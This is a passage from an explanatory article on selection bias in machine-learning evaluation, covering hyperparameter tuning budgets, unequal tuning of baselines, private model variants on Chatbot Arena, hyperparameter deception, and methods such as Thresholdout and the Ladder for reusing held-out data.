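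Even a perfect log of a researcher's runs would not show how much selection took place, because her earlier results influence which configurations she tries next. This is the forking-paths problem. Suppose she runs six trials and, after each one, would take one of three possible next steps depending on the result. She sees six configurations but could have seen 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364. The ceiling σ√(2 ln n) on the expected inflation from selection applies to a list of configurations fixed before the search, so n is 364 rather than 6. With σ = 1.26 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 validation images, the ceiling rises from 2.4 points to 4.3.

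The actual inflation may be much lower than that. If each configuration's luck is independent of the others', it makes no difference which branch she follows, and the best score among six equally good configurations is still about 1.6 points too high on average. But neighbouring configurations share some of their luck, so a search that follows a lucky result will inflate the score more than six similar configurations picked beforehand. Calculating how much more would require knowing what she would have done after results that never occurred, which she may not know herself. A tuning budget inferred from a published paper is therefore an estimate.

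Borrowed settings make the attempts even harder to count. The learning rate of 0.001 on the Delft web page is a default because many people found that it worked. Copying it is harmless and sensible when their trials were on other data, because any luck they had with their own validation images doesn't carry over to new ones.

The effect of selecting among many trials can carry over to other researchers who use the same benchmark. For example, a team might choose its weight decay after 100 trials on the CIFAR-10 validation images, and a student might then copy the value and run a single trial on those same images. Her score still benefits from the team's selection among 100 trials. If she reports it as an estimate of how well the model does on new photographs, it is too high for the same reason the team's score was.

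Search spaces can pass on the benefit of earlier trials in the same way. Franceschi and colleagues discuss neural architecture search, in which a program designs the layout of a network. Random search does surprisingly well there, possibly because years of experiments on a few well-known datasets have already narrowed the space to good designs. A researcher could log all 20 of her random trials in such a space and still owe much of the result to trials that other people ran and did not report.

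### How common hand-tuning is

*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) is the best-known count of how researchers tune hyperparameters. It put a few questions to authors at these two leading machine-learning conferences, and 35.6% responded for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. The vast majority of respondents whose papers had experiments had tuned hyperparameters, and almost half of these had done it by hand. Most of the rest used grid search. Respondents typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models. Most said that they had tuned their baselines too.

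A grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters already requires 81 runs, so many of these grids, with fewer than 50, must have been very coarse. A short search limits the best-of-n inflation, but it also makes a good method more likely to lose because nobody found good settings for it. Bouthillier and Varoquaux blame the cost of training for the small numbers.

The survey relied on volunteers who described their own work, and more than half of the authors did not reply. Nobody knows whether careful experimenters were more willing to answer, but if they were, the true share of hand-tuning was higher than the survey's figure of almost half.

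Later counts point the same way, though they measure different things. Hasebrook and colleagues followed their interviews with an online survey of 71 practitioners from universities and companies. More respondents had used hand-tuning than any other method, including Bayesian optimisation, grid search and random search. The survey asked about every method they had ever used, and only about 15% had used just one, so the answers do not show what share of models people tune by hand.

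*Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviews 99 studies that use deep learning to predict how well a program will run under different settings. In 63 of them, the researchers tuned their networks by hand. In 69 studies, the paper did not report how the researchers had converted the program's settings into numbers for the network, so the reviewers had to read the code or write to the authors. These counts do not cover the largest AI companies or tuning by software agents.

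### The runs behind a published model

Researchers occasionally do keep these records. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the training logs of an earlier project by Strubell and others, which had produced a language-processing model that labels the grammar of sentences. The paper about that model won an award at EMNLP, a leading conference in the field.

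Over 172 days, the team ran 123 small grid searches, totaling 4,789 jobs. The jobs lasted from three minutes, which indicates a crash, to nine days. Together they used 9,998 days of processor time, equivalent to about 60 graphics processors running continuously. Renting that much computing would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, compared with $52 to $175 for training the model once.

Each of the 123 grids had a defined list of values, and the logs covered all of them. But the outer search, in which somebody decided more than a hundred times what the next grid should contain, was hand-tuning.

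Using 4,789 as n in the best-of-n formula would be wrong, because the jobs include crashes and presumably much work on designs that the team abandoned, and they did not all compete for one score. At the other extreme, Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning the finished model for a new dataset would take 24 jobs. Although the two counts differ by a factor of 200, the ceiling σ√(2 ln n) is only 1.6 times as high for 4,789 trials as for 24. The large error comes from assuming that n is 1, as readers will tend to do when a paper describes a single configuration.

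AI companies do not publish logs of this kind, but some of their accounts give a rough idea of the scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates the share of three companies' research and development computing spending that went into final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese companies, it was 12.3% for Z.ai in the year ending in mid-2025 and 22.6% for MiniMax in the year ending in autumn 2025.

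The Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations in each, an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour and an assumed efficiency. These assumptions leave wide margins of error. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model about which the company disclosed little. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, plausibly 6% to 24%. The OpenAI figure is based on an earlier breakdown by Epoch AI, which took total spending from press reports.

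So roughly 77% to 90% of the money went to something other than the final runs. That share includes tuning, but also synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the cost. The figures also don't show how many configurations a company tried for any one score, since it can run thousands of small experiments for the price of one large one.

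### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection at AI companies is easier to see on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its ranking method gives each model the strength β that best fits all the votes, with the probability that model i beats model j set to 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). The strengths are then converted into scores, most of which are somewhat above 1,000.

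Companies could enter unreleased models under invented names, see how they did, and release only one. To find out how often this happened, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, drew 5,864 pairs of models from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. On the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images, they found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

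Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They argued that the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, which is the best-of-n effect again. To estimate its size, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single entry. A summary box in the paper still contains a larger figure from an earlier version, about 100 points for 10 variants.

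In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that a wider curve would have given a bigger effect. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds the more important objection that variants of a model can differ in quality, so a company that releases the best one has released a better model. Only the part of the gain that comes from lucky votes is bias, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. When the operators simulated identical variants, the highest-scoring of 50 was rated about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes.

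That estimate is reasonable. With 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores would average about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues revised their simulation to generate votes and fit the site's model, but it still gives the variants different true strengths. Its 50 points therefore come partly from better models and partly from luck, and the operators are right that these two effects should be separated.

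But variants do not always have 3,000 votes. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models in LMArena without telling its operators that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, as expected of identical models, and were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, a company that published only the higher score of two identical models would gain 6 points on average, and one that published the highest of 27 would gain about 21.

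Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The two scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the higher score could reflect a better model, better luck or both.

LMArena announced that it would label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. This should help because fresh votes carry no selection bias, but the size of the benefit depends on whether the site discards the earlier votes. If it pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, 60% of the bias remains.

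The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI had tested. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies knew about the option, because some had tested far more private variants than others and academic laboratories had tested none.

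Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of variants a company drops, and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. LMArena's announced plans included neither. The programmer Simon Willison found this omission the most disappointing part of its first public reply, because the withheld scores would show how well companies are doing at building useful models. Without those scores, outsiders can only estimate how many variants preceded a released model by questioning anonymous models one at a time, as Singh and colleagues did. That method gives only a minimum, and the answers from 14 of the private models they came across never showed who had made them.

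## Unequal tuning of new methods and baselines

The student ran six trials of the new layer and perhaps only one of the plain ResNet. Such unequal tuning can make a method score clearly higher than its baseline even when it is no better.

### Two identical methods

Suppose two methods, Old and New, are equally good. For either one, the accuracies of random configurations follow a bell curve with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also the test set is so large that every score equals the true accuracy. A researcher tries 5 random configurations of Old and 100 of New, and reports the best score for each.

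Suppose a researcher tries 5 hyperparameter settings for a method called Old and 100 for one called New, and the accuracy of both methods follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 5 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it. On average, she will therefore report about 91.2% for Old and 92.5% for New, a 1.3-point lead that comes entirely from trying more settings for New.

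| Trials of Old | Best of Old, on average | Best of 100 trials of New, on average | Chance that New wins |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 83% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 67% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50% |

The last column does not depend on the bell curve. With 5 trials of Old and 100 of New, all 105 configurations come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Since 100 of them are trials of New, New wins with probability 100/105.

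Fresh test data would not remove this lead, because her configuration of New is better than her configuration of Old. Her mistake is to conclude that New is the better method. The lead is proportional to the spread of the bell curve, so unequal tuning matters little for methods whose settings hardly affect the score.

She might instead copy published settings for Old that were chosen from 100 trials on another dataset. Let r be the correlation between a configuration's accuracy on the two datasets. On her dataset, the copied configuration scores on average 2.51 × r standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.5, she gets 91.3% on average, about the same as from six trials on her own data.

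### Re-tuned language models and image generators

Several teams have repeated published comparisons after properly tuning the older methods. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) did this for networks that predict the next word of a text. It compared a baseline from 1997, the LSTM, with the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

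On Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, the best earlier LSTM of similar size had a perplexity of 69.0, compared with 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs 24 million weights and tuned them automatically, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The LSTM, the oldest design, then moved from last place to first with 58.3, ahead of NAS at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2.

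They suspect that the highway network gained least because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, and they call such tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". Tuning explains only part of the LSTM's improvement, because they also gave it shortcuts between layers and, in some versions, an extra step that shrinks its output. That step alone improved results by 2 to 5 points in several cases. NAS got the same additions, so the final comparison between it and the LSTM is fair.

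To check whether the tuner had just found lucky runs, they also retrained the best configurations with new seeds. They concluded that a difference of 1.0 in perplexity is reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS is 1.4, not far above that threshold.

Their experiment also measured the effect of reusing settings tuned on a different dataset. Earlier papers had reported results on Wikitext-2 using settings tuned for Penn Treebank. With such settings, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, worse than the tuned highway network (75.6) and the tuned NAS (69.8). After tuning on Wikitext-2, the same LSTM reached 65.9, better than both.

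On a third dataset, where models predict one character at a time, a published highway network remained slightly ahead of the LSTM, though Melis and colleagues had trained their models for only about a tenth as long. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported similar results on the two word-level datasets with a plain LSTM.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They used the same basic network design for nearly all the variants and tried 100 random hyperparameter configurations for each variant on each of four image datasets. They then retrained each best configuration 50 times with new seeds. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical measure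 of how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

They repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to see what a researcher with less computing power would have found. A weaker variant with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently outperforms the "non-saturating" version from the original GAN paper.

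Lucic and colleagues' own results show some differences between the variants. One later variant, WGAN, had a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though the difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) and large on photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0). Another variant did better than both on faces (30.0) but much worse on digits (20.3). Lucic and colleagues also picked the winners by comparing generated images with test images. Every variant got this advantage, so it should distort the scores more than the ranking. The study is strong evidence that budgets can decide a comparison, but weaker evidence that the variants are equal.

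### Weak baselines that spread by citation

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find, for example, other photographs of the same bird species. Papers reported that new loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise) more than doubled the accuracy achieved with the contrastive loss from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested these claims by tuning 14 methods on three datasets. Each method got 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation with 4-fold cross-validation, followed by ten training runs with the best settings.

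On bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, the highest of the 14 methods. It scored 81.8% on cars, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and 73.1% on product photographs, against 76.2%. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as roughly flat, which is fair for the birds, but newer methods kept a lead of three to four points on the other two datasets. That lead is real but far smaller than a doubling, and some of it comes from picking the best of a dozen newer methods.

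Some of the weak baseline scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. It also set one hyperparameter of the triplet loss, another old method, to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers mostly cited the low scores instead of running the old methods again. One team's poor settings can therefore give every new method an advantage for years, even if each later team tunes its own method modestly.

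Most of the papers also had no validation set and tuned on the test images. A widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger starting network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network found a correct match for 48.7% of the birds, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Musgrave and colleagues corrected these faults and the unequal tuning together, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

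### Recommender systems

The most persistent re-tuning work concerns recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed deep-learning recommenders, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned several simple methods with 35 trials of Bayesian optimisation each. Most of these methods recommend items similar to those a user already liked. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found the same for 11 of 12 neural methods.

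One of the seven was a neural network with a memory component. Its paper gave the network's best settings but did not explain how the baselines were tuned. On one dataset, the network placed the right item among its top five suggestions 42.0% of the time. A method that suggests the most popular items to everyone did so 54.3% of the time. The paper had not included this method.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the neural methods with the hyperparameters their inventors had published, which is reasonable because they used the same data, code and evaluation. But if an inventor had searched badly, the neural method was now the under-tuned one. They also compared each neural method with several simple ones, and the best of several methods has an advantage over a single method. This advantage matters little when nearly all the simple methods win, as they often did, but it weakens the evidence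 from narrower wins.

*Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) tested seven neural recommenders on three datasets, once after 10 to 50 tuning trials and once with arbitrary hyperparameter values from the usual ranges. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. On a set of film ratings, the worst tuned model scored 0.100 on nDCG, a ranking measure where higher is better, and the best untuned one scored 0.071. Researchers could therefore have made any of the seven models appear to beat the other six by tuning only that model.

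Few researchers would set a baseline's values that carelessly, so this is a worst case, but readers usually cannot rule it out. Shehzad and Jannach also checked 21 recommender papers from 2022 conferences and found that only two fully documented the tuning of both the new model and the baselines. Six gave no information about the baselines' settings.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A milder and more realistic test compares tuned models with models run at a software library's default settings. Berling, Svahn and Said (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, did this for six models in RecBole, a popular library for recommender research. The table shows the models' nDCG scores on film ratings.

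| Model | Default settings | Best of a full grid search | Gain |
|--|--|--|--|
| EASE | 0.2789 | 0.2865 | 3% |
| RecVAE | 0.2625 | 0.2633 | 0.3% |
| SGL | 0.2489 | 0.2555 | 3% |
| MultiVAE | 0.2404 | 0.2520 | 5% |
| ItemKNN | 0.2345 | 0.2391 | 2% |
| NeuMF | 0.1870 | 0.2266 | 21% |

The six models rank in the same order in both columns. If a researcher tuned one model and left its rival at the defaults, the order would reverse in only one of the 15 possible pairs, with MultiVAE overtaking SGL. These are validation scores, so the gains are if anything too large. Good defaults therefore protect a comparison fairly well, at least on a dataset as familiar as this one. But new methods usually claim improvements of a few percent, and a gain of 2 to 5% from tuning alone is enough to produce one.

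The same study found that RecBole can cause unequal tuning by stopping a random or Bayesian search after ten trials in a row without improvement, a rule that its main documentation does not mention. Searches over 45 to 100 configurations typically ended after 10 to 12 trials. A researcher could believe that she had searched a baseline's whole space when she had tried about a tenth of it. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for evaluating recommenders, recommends at least 40 trials. However, the early stop did little harm in this study. The largest shortfall from the full grid was 0.0067, for NeuMF, and most searches came within 0.002 of it.

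In survival prediction, which estimates the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, unequal tuning has often put new methods at a disadvantage. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight earlier benchmarks whose authors had no method of their own to promote. Most recommended the Cox model, a statistical method from 1972, as the default. But two of them included no deep-learning methods, another included three without tuning them, and a fourth did not tune its deep-learning methods systematically.

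Dening and colleagues ran a full grid search for nearly all of the ten methods they compared on 49 datasets. A deep-learning method called DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and first on larger ones. They still recommend a version of the Cox model for small and medium datasets. Their ranking on large datasets is biased toward methods that finished, because any method that crashed or ran out of time got the worst rank. They also did not run the deep-learning methods untuned, so the study does not show how much of the old verdict came from poor tuning and how much from small datasets.

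### Choosing where to search

Two methods can get the same number of trials and still be compared unfairly, because researchers choose which values the search may try. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on batches of 32 images. FastAP did poorly at that batch size but caught up with the other methods when the researchers raised it to 256. Shehzad and Jannach found a paper that fixed the size of every model's internal representation "for fair comparison", although the best size differs between models.

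The choice has been most contentious for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Two simple ones are stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and the same method with momentum. Adam also divides each step by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

change in weight = −α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients, v is an average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Researchers normally leave ε at its default of 0.00000001. But if they make ε much larger than √v, the denominator is practically constant and the update becomes −(α/ε) · m, which is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam can therefore imitate momentum, provided that the search includes large values of ε and adjusts α to match.

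In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue that, with enough tuning, an optimizer should never do worse than one it can imitate. Consistent with this, they found that Adam and similar methods never did worse than momentum or plain gradient descent. Earlier studies had ranked the optimizers differently, but Choi and colleagues showed that changing the search space could produce results that contradicted those rankings. They suggest that the search space may be the most important single explanation for the earlier rankings.

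The argument depends on having enough trials, since a wider space is harder to search. In the earlier example, 23 random trials gave a 95% chance of success because one eighth of the space was good. If widening the space reduces that share to one fortieth, a researcher needs 119 trials for the same chance. A search for Adam can therefore be unfair either because its space is too narrow to include the best settings or because it has too few trials to find them in a wide space. Someone who can run only 20 trials may reasonably prefer the simpler optimizer.

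### Hyperparameter deception

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) formalized this problem and named it hyperparameter deception. A comparison suffers from it if one reasonable search would lead a researcher to conclude that method J beats method K, while another would lead her to conclude that it doesn't. This can happen even when the researcher is honest.

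Cooper and colleagues' main example repeats a well-known experiment by Wilson and colleagues, who trained an image-recognition network called VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The original search tried a range of learning rates for each optimizer and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Repeating that search gave the original result, with SGD and momentum ahead of Adam. When Cooper and colleagues also searched over Adam's ε, all three optimizers did about equally well. Both experiments had repeated runs and error bars, but a significance test would not have revealed the problem, because it accounts for chance variation between runs and not for the choice of search space.

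An appendix to the paper gives an even simpler case, with a language model and two kinds of momentum. Nesterov momentum performed better when the grid of learning rates was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but ordinary momentum performed better when the grid was 10, 20, 30 and 40.

To reason about such cases, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead the researcher. It can run searches with any permitted search space and any random seed, throw away results it dislikes, and show her the rest. It stands for the worst that could happen through careless or arbitrary choices. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe against a demon with computing budget t if, for every claim p,

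¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Here B means "the researcher concludes", ¬ means "not", and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within an expected time t". The demon must not be able to choose whether she concludes p or the opposite. This resembles the forking-paths argument, since it concerns searches she could have run but didn't.

A more skeptical researcher can always meet this condition by concluding p only if her results support p and no demon with budget t could have produced results supporting not-p. If the demon can make her accept p, then it cannot produce results supporting not-p, so it cannot make her accept not-p as well. But she usually cannot know what the demon could have produced.

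Defended random search is a practical version of this idea. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs K × R random trials and keeps all of them.
2. She splits them into R groups of K trials.
3. She draws a conclusion from each group as if it were the whole experiment.
4. She accepts a conclusion only if all R groups agree, and otherwise concludes nothing.

Lucky results in one group can no longer decide the outcome. Cooper and colleagues prove that the procedure is safe if R is at least √(t · e^(γK) / K), where t is measured in trials. γ limits how much the permitted search spaces may differ, so that no set of configurations is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another.

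The number of trials the researcher needs grows only with the square root of t, so guarding against a demon with 100 times the budget takes ten times as many trials. But it grows exponentially with γK. Suppose each group has 10 trials and the demon can run 10,000. If γ is 0.1, so that the permitted spaces differ by at most about 10%, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If γ is 1, she needs about 47,000 trials, nearly five times as many as the demon.

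The theorem also does not cover the example that motivated it, because γ is infinite between a search that fixes ε at one value and a search that spreads it over a range. The guarantee applies only after someone has chosen a sensible range. Cooper and colleagues did this with a preliminary search, which moved ε up to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², and they acknowledge that any defense depends on such choices. The guarantee also ensures only that conclusions are consistent, so if every permitted search space leaves out the best settings for one method, all the groups can agree on the wrong answer.

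For their own experiment they relaxed the rule. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer, drew 11 sets of results at random, and took a majority vote on whether the older optimizer was better than Adam. They repeated the draw and vote 10,000 times and accepted a conclusion only if enough of the votes agreed.

| Claim | Votes against the claim | Agreement required: 75% | 80% | 90% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
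| SGD is better than Adam | 78.8% | Rejected | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Momentum is better than Adam | 83.2% | Rejected | Rejected | No conclusion |

Drawing no conclusion is sensible given how similar the optimizers were. The table also shows that the required level of agreement is one more choice, which a researcher needs to fix beforehand. If she sets it at 75% after seeing 78.8%, she has made another choice that depends on the results. Comparing three optimizers on one network and one dataset took 600 training runs, and the strictest setting left both questions open.

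### The case for tuning baselines less

Researchers have two main defenses for tuning baselines less. One is the amount of computing required, which is a serious constraint for large models. The GAN study took about 6.85 years of computing on a single graphics processor, and Melis and colleagues warn that equally careful work on machine translation would take substantially more computing.

Limited compute is a much weaker excuse for not tuning baselines that train quickly. In the RecBole study, full grid searches took one minute for EASE and 12 minutes for ItemKNN, compared with 985 minutes for SGL, the slowest neural model. EASE, a linear model with a single hyperparameter, had the best score of all six. Shehzad and Jannach likewise found that EASE would have beaten all seven of their tuned neural models on all three datasets. Anyone with enough compute to develop a neural recommender can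 spend 13 minutes tuning two simple baselines. When both methods need a lot of compute, it is reasonable to run fewer trials for both, but not 100 for one and 5 for the other.

The other defense is that a new method needs exploration because nobody knows yet which learning rates work for it, whereas a baseline comes with years of published experience. This is partly right. The RecBole defaults were close to the best settings for five of the six models, and copying them took little effort. But published experience helps only as far as it transfers to the new data, and in the Wikitext-2 experiment, relying on it made the LSTM's perplexity more than 10 points worse. Lucic and colleagues also found that the settings recommended by the inventors of GAN variants needed further tuning.

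The extra trials can skew a comparison even when exploration requires them, because a trial that teaches a researcher which settings work also finds her a good configuration. She can separate the two effects by exploring on one dataset and comparing methods on others. Lucic and colleagues also tried this. They searched wide ranges on a dataset of clothing images, narrowed the ranges by hand, and then gave every variant 50 trials within them on each dataset. The narrowed ranges carried over well for the non-saturating GAN but less well for WGAN, which had scored better when they searched the wide ranges on every dataset.

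## Reusing the same held-out data: theory and measurements

Even with a fair tuning budget, a comparison can be biased if researchers keep reusing the same test examples. Researchers have scored models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009, and new papers routinely build on settings that did well on them. In theory, this reuse could make the scores almost meaningless, but its measured effect has mostly been small, except on small test sets and in comparisons where only one method was tuned on the test data.

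### How large the error can get

Suppose a researcher picks k models before looking at a test set of n examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays by chance, puts the probability that one model's test accuracy is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, these probabilities at worst add up:

P(any of the k models is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

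To keep this probability at a fixed small value, ε has to grow like √(ln k / n). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, that is √(6.9 / 10,000), or about 3 percentage points. ε grows with k as slowly as in the best-of-n formula.

In hand-tuning, each model depends on earlier scores, so the bound has to cover every model the researcher could have tried. In the earlier example, that was 364 models instead of 6. If each score leads her to one of two next models, k trials allow about 2ᵏ possible models. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is about 0.69k, so k replaces ln k in the bound, and the error can grow like √(k / n). For the same 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, √(k / n) is about 32 percentage points.

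| Trials | Models fixed in advance, √(ln k / n) | Models that depend on earlier scores, √(k / n) |
|--|--|--|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 32 points |

These figures ignore constant factors, but the faster growth is real. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that achieves it on a test with hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. The attacker submits k lists of random labels and sees the score of each.
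2. He keeps the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each example, he takes the majority vote of the lists he kept, and submits the result.

Each list the attacker kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. For 1,000 lists and 10,000 labels, a rough calculation gives the vote a score of about 57%, while the best single list would score about 51.6%. The attacker knows nothing about the task, so the vote would get 50% on new examples.

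Researchers do not tune neural networks this way. A person who uses a score to choose the next learning rate probably learns much less about individual test labels than the attacker does. The √(k / n) rate is therefore a worst case, and the theory does not show how close ordinary hand-tuning comes to it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse. They proposed putting a program between the researcher and the held-out data, so that she sees holdout scores only through it. The program, Thresholdout, works as follows:

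1. The researcher submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. She learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
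4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Computer scientists first developed it to protect personal records in databases, but here it stops the researcher from fitting her next model to particular holdout examples. The number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times she overfits grows more slowly than n².

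Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The holdout accuracy was too high because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

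The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. The theorem's formulas require about 7 million holdout examples to keep every answer within 5 points of the truth for 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those parameter values for direct use and chose looser ones themselves.

Large neural networks cause another difficulty. A network that has memorised its training images scores near 100% on them and perhaps 93% on the holdout set, so the gap exceeds the threshold on every question and each one uses up budget. Dwork and colleagues point to a way around this, since the training score serves only as a first guess and the guarantee holds for a guess from any other source. A researcher could instead use the score on an ordinary validation set, and would then use up budget only when that score differed from the holdout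 score by more than the threshold.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants only need to know who has the best model. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, scores submissions on one part of the hidden test labels for a public leaderboard. It keeps the other part for a final ranking. Kaggle limits how often participants submit, but it reports each public score to five decimal places. The Ladder reveals less:

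1. The leaderboard stores a participant's best score so far.
2. When the participant submits a new model, the program scores it on the hidden labels.
3. If the new score beats the old one by more than a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

With a margin of half a point, a participant who stands at 93.0% and submits a model that scores 93.2% still sees 93.0%. If the next model scores 93.7%, she sees 93.5%. A second version replaces the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the two models, recalculated for each comparison.

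The Ladder limits the number of paths an adaptive search can take, because most submissions get the same answer, "no improvement". If the published score moves in one-point steps, it can change only about 100 times, however many models a participant submits. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error grows no faster than the cube root of (ln k)/n. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about computing, no efficient method can keep its answers accurate for more than about n² adaptively chosen questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best model.

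For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the cube-root rate gives an error of 9 points, compared with 32 for ordinary scoring in the worst case. With the theorem's constants included, the guarantee is about 16 points, too large to help someone compare models half a point apart. Below about 50 trials, the cube-root rate is larger than ordinary scoring's worst-case rate of √(k / n). The researchers in Bouthillier and Varoquaux's conference survey typically trained fewer than 50 models, so the guarantee would not have helped them.

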